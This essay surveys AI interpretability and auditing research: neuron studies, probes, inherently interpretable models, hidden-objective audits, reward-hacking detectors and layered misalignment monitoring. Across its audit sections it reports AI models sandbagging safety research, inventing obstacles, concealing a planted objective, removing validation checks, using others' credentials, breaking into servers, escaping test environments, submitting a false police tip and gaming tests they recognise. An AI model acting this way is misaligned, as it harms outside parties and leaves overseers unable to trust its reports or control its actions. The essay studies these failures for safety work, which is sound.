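The newest models may be harder to check by reading their written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work.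 It now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including ways to detect misconduct that a model does not put into words.

Training a model to write more acceptable reasoning would not necessarily help, because the model would learn to make its reasoning acceptable just as it does its other outputs. The experiments with human evaluators and debate judges showed how readily training produces text that persuades a judge without being right.

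### Reading single neurons

A neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, from the network's current state. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the state, which later layers use. To find out what a neuron does, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, look for what they have in common, and switch the neuron off to see how the output changes.

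For years, working out why a trained model does what it does seemed hopeless, because many neurons responded to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image-recognition model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned to *sparse autoencoders*, separate models that describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, but the results were disappointing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams extracted different features from the same AI, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to text unrelated to religion.

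In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, showed that tracing a computation through neurons takes no more components than tracing it through autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, based on his work at the interpretability company Goodfire. He examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

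In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Cammarata says the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages.

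Two studies in November tested neurons more directly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. From the description alone, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage that any simulation could repair.

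*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the network's state instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to questions about password-cracking software and to questions about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name John, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

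#### What neurons can reveal

These results make it much more plausible that researchers can interpret the parts of a network, but understanding the parts may not be enough. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times' account of his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Even if researchers understood 97% of a million neurons, 30,000 would remain unexplained.

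How researchers describe a neuron may also depend on which text they look at. The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that interpretability research began partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet. A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text might not fit its behaviour in those situations.

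Inspecting neurons has nonetheless revealed at least one failure that test scores concealed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Developers judge it by how badly the model then does on a test of that knowledge. Most of the methods they examined appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and inspecting the neurons helped to show how. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

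Other tools turn a network's whole state into words. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the state partway through the network and skips to the final step, which picks the next word. Hugging Face's *J-Space* illustrates it with the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" If the intermediate state points to "spider", the model has probably identified the animal, even if it never writes the word. A tool from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder, writes a description of the network's activity. Anthropic found that these descriptions could reveal when a model suspected it was being tested but had not written so.

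### Several explanations for the same model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found brain areas that apparently responded to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar results in AI. There, researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and it did better than chance even though the model had learned nothing.

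A probe can succeed even on a random network, perhaps because the network still turns different words into different numbers. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can guard against misreading that success by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results.

That comparison doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit the trained model equally well, a problem the review calls non-identifiability. This can happen because the evidence is too limited. For example, a cow detector trained only on cows in fields might be responding to grass or to anything green. It can also happen because the model has more than one way of producing the same behaviour.

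Suppose a hiring model marks women down using two clues, a gap in the work history and membership of a women's sports club, and either clue is enough for a rejection. If a researcher switches off only the part that detects the gap, or only the part that detects the club, the model still rejects a woman with both, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the part doesn't matter. Only switching off both reveals the discrimination. A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to try, and some behaviour may have three or more backups.

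The review recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation has to answer, measure how often it answers them correctly, and report the uncertainty, rather than look for the one true explanation. On this view, two explanations can describe the hiring model differently and still be equally useful to an employer, as long as both correctly predict what happens to an application when the applicant's sex changes. But the employer still has to think of the right questions, and explanations were supposed to reveal problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

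### Building readability into training

Another response is to design the model so that its explanation is part of the computation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built Steerling-8B this way at the company Guide Labs. It is a language model with about 8 billion weights. They assembled a list of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then placed a layer of these concepts just before the step that scores each possible next word, along with an "unknown" channel for everything the list doesn't cover.

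Each word's score is an exact sum of contributions. For example, the score of "guilty" might be 3.0, with 2.1 from the concept "criminal law", 0.6 from "courtroom drama" and 0.3 from the unknown channel. A developer can therefore calculate, before running the model, that turning off "courtroom drama" will lower the score to 2.4.

Madsen and colleagues trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power and found that the concept layer imposed a small penalty that stayed the same as models grew. Larger models also matched the concepts better. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This is good evidence that a readable language model can also perform well, though 8 billion weights is small by current standards.

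The exact sum covers only the last step. It shows that "criminal law" raised the score of "guilty", but the layers that computed how strongly the concept applied are as hard to interpret as those in any other network. The concept labels come from a program, so they are stand-ins with errors of their own. A fault that matches none of the 33,000 concepts would fall into the unknown channel.

### Judging the explanations

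Someone has to decide whether an explanation is good, and this brings back the problem of proxies. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways to do it:

- People do the real task with the explanation, and researchers check whether they do it better. For example, doctors might catch more of a model's errors.
- People do a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation.
- Nobody takes part, and researchers use a formal measure such as how few inputs the explanation mentions.

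The third needs the fewest resources and is the easiest to optimise. But an explanation of the pneumonia model that mentioned only age and blood pressure would score well for brevity but leave out asthma. As Wahi's case showed, optimisation can also make a system's explanations far more acceptable to a model judge without making the system any more precise.

The 95% accuracy of Goodfire's neuron descriptions is also a proxy. It measures how well the descriptions distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random ones. Suppose a description is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron is active in one passage in a hundred. Among 10,000 passages, the description would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. A description can therefore score well on this test and still mislead someone searching for a rare behaviour.

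Only the first method measures what people want from an explanation, but it needs people with the right expertise and faults that the researchers already know about. Researchers can create such faults by training a model to misbehave, then check whether investigators find out why. In one test, Anthropic had AI agents investigate a model it had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read the natural language descriptions of the model's activity found the cause more often than agents that could not.

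## Can testing a finished model's behaviour reveal what the proxy missed?

A developer can also look for faults without examining the network's internals, by giving the finished model tasks and checking the results. This is called a behavioural audit. Training against a fault requires describing it in advance, but an auditor, like someone reading a model's explanations, only has to recognise a fault when they see it.

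In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while practising on web forms. Few people would think to rule this out when listing a language model's duties, but almost anyone who read the record would object to it.

Wang and colleagues define the *proxy gap* as an output's true reward minus its proxy reward. Nobody can calculate this gap, but an auditor can look for obvious cases, where an output would score well in training but people would reject it. Finding one proves that there is a fault, but a fault could still go undetected however many acceptable outputs the auditor sees.

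### How an audit proceeds

Suppose the employer in the hiring example audits its model:

1. *Choose situations.* The auditors take 1,000 past applications for a range of jobs.
2. *Run the model.* They record its decision on each one.
3. *Read the results.* One auditor notices that several strong candidates whom the model rejected had a break of about nine months in their work history.
4. *Form and test a hypothesis.* The auditors copy 200 applications, add a nine-month break to each copy and run both versions. The decisions differ for 24 pairs, and in 20 of those the model rejected only the version with the break. If the break made no difference, a split at least this lopsided against it would happen about once in 1,300 tries.
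5. *Trace the cause.* They search the training data and find that supervisors gave lower ratings to people returning from maternity leave.

Nobody had to define ethical hiring, or even think of maternity leave, before step 3.

OpenAI's researchers did much the same with GPT-6 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. They noticed that on safety research the model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. OpenAI's automatic monitors raised no alarm in most of these sessions. The researchers then wrote matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making models more capable, and measured the share of items on a hidden rubric that the model completed. It completed about 10% when the work was presented as safety research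 and 16% when it was presented as making models more capable. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the difference by half.

Rewarding each task separately could not have revealed this fault, because it appears only when someone compares the two versions. The cause is unsettled. Marcus Williams of OpenAI sees no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats the tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly.

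### An experiment with a planted objective

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by planting a fault themselves.

"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes an experiment in which researchers used invented documents to teach a language model that the reward models used in training have 52 particular biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. It also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general objective, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

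Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to draw out unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

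The result is encouraging for developers, who have the weights and data, but discouraging for outsiders. The test was also fairly generous, because the teams knew there was probably something to find and the training data included documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit. Real training data rarely describe a model's faults so directly. With only one model and four teams, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of access from the skill of the fourth team.

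The planted fault also shows why the last step is the hardest. It is easy to see that a recipe for roast vegetables should not include chocolate, but much harder to infer from a habit of adding chocolate that the model is trying to please its reward model.

### Auditors that are AI systems

Reading transcripts takes people a long time, so laboratories have begun to use AI agents for the work. In 2025 Anthropic tested an agent on the model with the planted objective. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the root cause in 13% of its investigations. When a supervising agent combined the findings of many investigations, the figure rose to 42%.

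If each investigation succeeded independently 13% of the time, ten of them would include at least one correct account 75% of the time. But someone would still have to tell which of the ten accounts was correct, the kind of judgement the agents were meant to supply.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked. Some tools that performed well on their own did not improve the results of an agent that used them. Audit results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. The detection rate for one kind of planted fault may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another, or for faults that arose by accident.

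OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that test the company's own models by changing a task or its surroundings, watching what the model does and adapting their next attempt. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These faults are more relevant than ones planted for a test, but the total number of them is unknown, so nobody can give a detection rate.

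Detection rates do exist for a narrower job, which is reading a finished transcript and deciding whether the agent cheated. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, use a collection called Terminal-Wrench, in which researchers had told AI agents to cheat on programming tasks. Language models then judged the transcripts. The table gives the share of cheating they caught when 5% of honest transcripts also raised an alarm:

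| What the judge could read | Cheating caught |
| --- | --- |
| Actions, written reasoning and the instruction to cheat | 82% |
| Actions and reasoning, with mentions of cheating reworded | 62% |
| Actions only | 44% |

The judges did much worse without the agent's written reasoning, which is a concern because the newest models put less of their reasoning into words. Belenky and colleagues also trained a very small model to detect cheating. On their test set it caught 83% of cases, compared with 71% for the language-model judge, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost. A version trained on actions alone caught only 23%, because much of the cheating it missed looked like ordinary browsing through files.

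A false-alarm rate of 5% is also far too high for a large laboratory. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for a report in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At 5%, a judge would have flagged about 24 million honest ones. With a stricter threshold, the judge would flag fewer honest transcripts but miss more cheating.

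### What two laboratories found in 2026

The false police tip is one case in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal effect on the outside world.

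Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one evaluation in which a university's public analysis tool returned an error. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used it to run commands there and completed the calculation. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which the model works round an obstacle when it should stop.

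The signal that missed this behaviour was probably the reward for finishing tasks, although Anthropic has not shown this by experiment. A verifier that checks only whether the calculation is right gives full marks both to a model that used the public tool and to one that broke into the server. It gives nothing to a model that stops and reports the error, so training on this check can reward a model for persisting even when that means breaking in.

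The police tip looks more like the result of an incomplete list of prohibited actions. Someone had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it wrote a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named there, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic interprets the transcript as the model producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

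The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable", although they had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on. Nobody needed expert judgement to see what was wrong with the tip. The transcript existed all along, but nobody had read it with this sort of fault in mind. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment. The first results, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), showed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

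OpenAI's disclosure concerns speed. On 29 October the company published OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), an account of the layered system that watches its models as they train and work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the layers:

- Activation probes flag anything suspicious in the model's internal state and accept many false alarms.
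- A reviewing model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions.
- An investigating agent reconstructs the whole case and can run code to check the evidence.

The most serious cases go to people. On sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert anyone.

OpenAI also forwards a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, which lets it estimate how much they miss. If reviewers found three problems in that sample, the probes would probably have missed about 60 in total. The most sensitive activity, including reinforcement learning of OpenAI's leading models, goes straight to the reviewing model.

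The July escape began during internal cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, according to a Spanish-language news report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The agents then ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved the system after studying this incident, so the replay is a weak test of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

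A case in September is better evidence. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. As in Anthropic's cases, a score for solving the task would not have penalised the model for leaving its environment.

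### No set of tests is complete

OpenAI accepts that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and calls its own evaluations proxies. Even showing that one kind of failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, as with the medical chatbot, takes about 30,000 conversations without that failure.

The way testers choose situations affects what they miss. A random sample of real use can show how common a fault is but will probably miss rare ones. An auditor agent that adapts its prompts is much better at finding rare faults, but its results do not show how often they would happen in ordinary use. A fixed set of tests lets a developer compare one model with the next, but only on known faults.

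OpenAI also takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. If the work involves tools, a second language model simulates the tools' responses. This covers a wider range of tasks than invented tests do, though users may bring new kinds of tasks once a more capable model is available.

Some faults will appear only after release. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes training models to help users and then having a reasoning model study how users react, including signs of trouble that the users have not noticed. This can find failures nobody thought to test for. It will probably work less well on faults that please people, since most users who enjoy a flattering answer will not react as if something is wrong.

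### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, and misbehaves in 0.1% of the cases it thinks are tests and 1% of the cases it thinks are real. The measured misbehaviour rate will be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.19%, about a fifth of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

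Models already recognise tests often enough to matter. Bengio and colleagues list evaluation awareness among the behaviours that have become a major challenge to safety testing in practice. The BrowseComp benchmark tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers, so its score in those cases did not measure searching. According to Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's tests found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

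The effect does not always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the company had expected. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking models even though their absolute figures were inaccurate.

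A model's mistaken belief that it is being tested can cause harm directly. In the cases Anthropic reported in September, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. What the model had been told matters when judging its intentions from those transcripts, but not when judging the damage.

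Developers can make tests more realistic, but they have to keep improving them. OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, and that even in a test built from real conversations, inconsistent responses from a simulated tool can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, as OpenAI did with warnings, at least shows how much the two differ.

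### When the auditor cannot tell

An audit relies on somebody recognising a violation, which is easy with a false murder tip and much harder with a plan for a transit system or a long research project. To someone who does not know the code, the obstacles GPT-6 Astra invented in its reports look the same as real ones. The researchers could measure the underperformance because they had written tasks with a rubric of expected results. An unsolved research problem has no such rubric, and slow progress may simply mean that the problem is hard.

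AI auditors don't remove this difficulty. Bengio and colleagues warn that as developers use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

Auditors may also disagree about what counts as a violation. The employer's auditors can change only the address on each application and show that a model favours local applicants. But the two managers already disagreed about whether that is unfair, and reading transcripts won't settle their disagreement.

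### Repairing faults without losing the check

Training a model on examples of the faults auditors find is the obvious way to fix them, but it can make later audits less reliable, because the findings become another proxy for the model to satisfy. If a developer trains on every finding, the model may pass the auditors' checks while the developer has no separate way of knowing whether it has improved. Keeping all the findings out of training preserves an independent check, but it means releasing a model with known faults.

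OpenAI's October account discusses monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do. The company also turns auditors' findings into fixed tests for comparing models and trying out repairs. Others can use these tests to look for the same faults. Anthropic describes its own case studies, such as an agent that alters records or hides a code change, as anchor points for this kind of measurement. But a developer who keeps choosing whichever version of a model passes the tests is also optimising against them, though more slowly than by training.

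Some repairs avoid the problem by changing something other than the model's response to the auditor. Anthropic moved some evaluations offline and restricted its web tools. It also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run and alerts a person, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These measures leave the model's tendency to persist in place, so they protect only the places where the company has installed them. Where the cause is known, it is better to correct the signal that produced the fault. The makers of the hospital software did this by replacing the cost label, and the researchers' count of illnesses remained a separate check on the result.

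Developers can also hold some findings back from training, as they can with requirements. If auditors have confirmed 40 similar faults, the developer can train on 30 and test whether the repair also fixes the other 10. Once the developer changes the model in response to that test, the auditors need to find new faults for the next one.

Outside auditors offer another independent check. In 2025 Anthropic ran its alignment tests on four OpenAI models while OpenAI tested Anthropic's, and each company relaxed some external safety filters for the tests. The testers used the models through programming interfaces, not the chat products most people use, so the results may not apply exactly to those products.

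A developer short of time can delay the release, which gives auditors time to look for new examples of a fault after a repair. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed longer to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Delay is expensive, but for a fault such as breaking into other people's servers, it is hard to justify either releasing the model unrepaired or trusting a repair tested only on the original examples.
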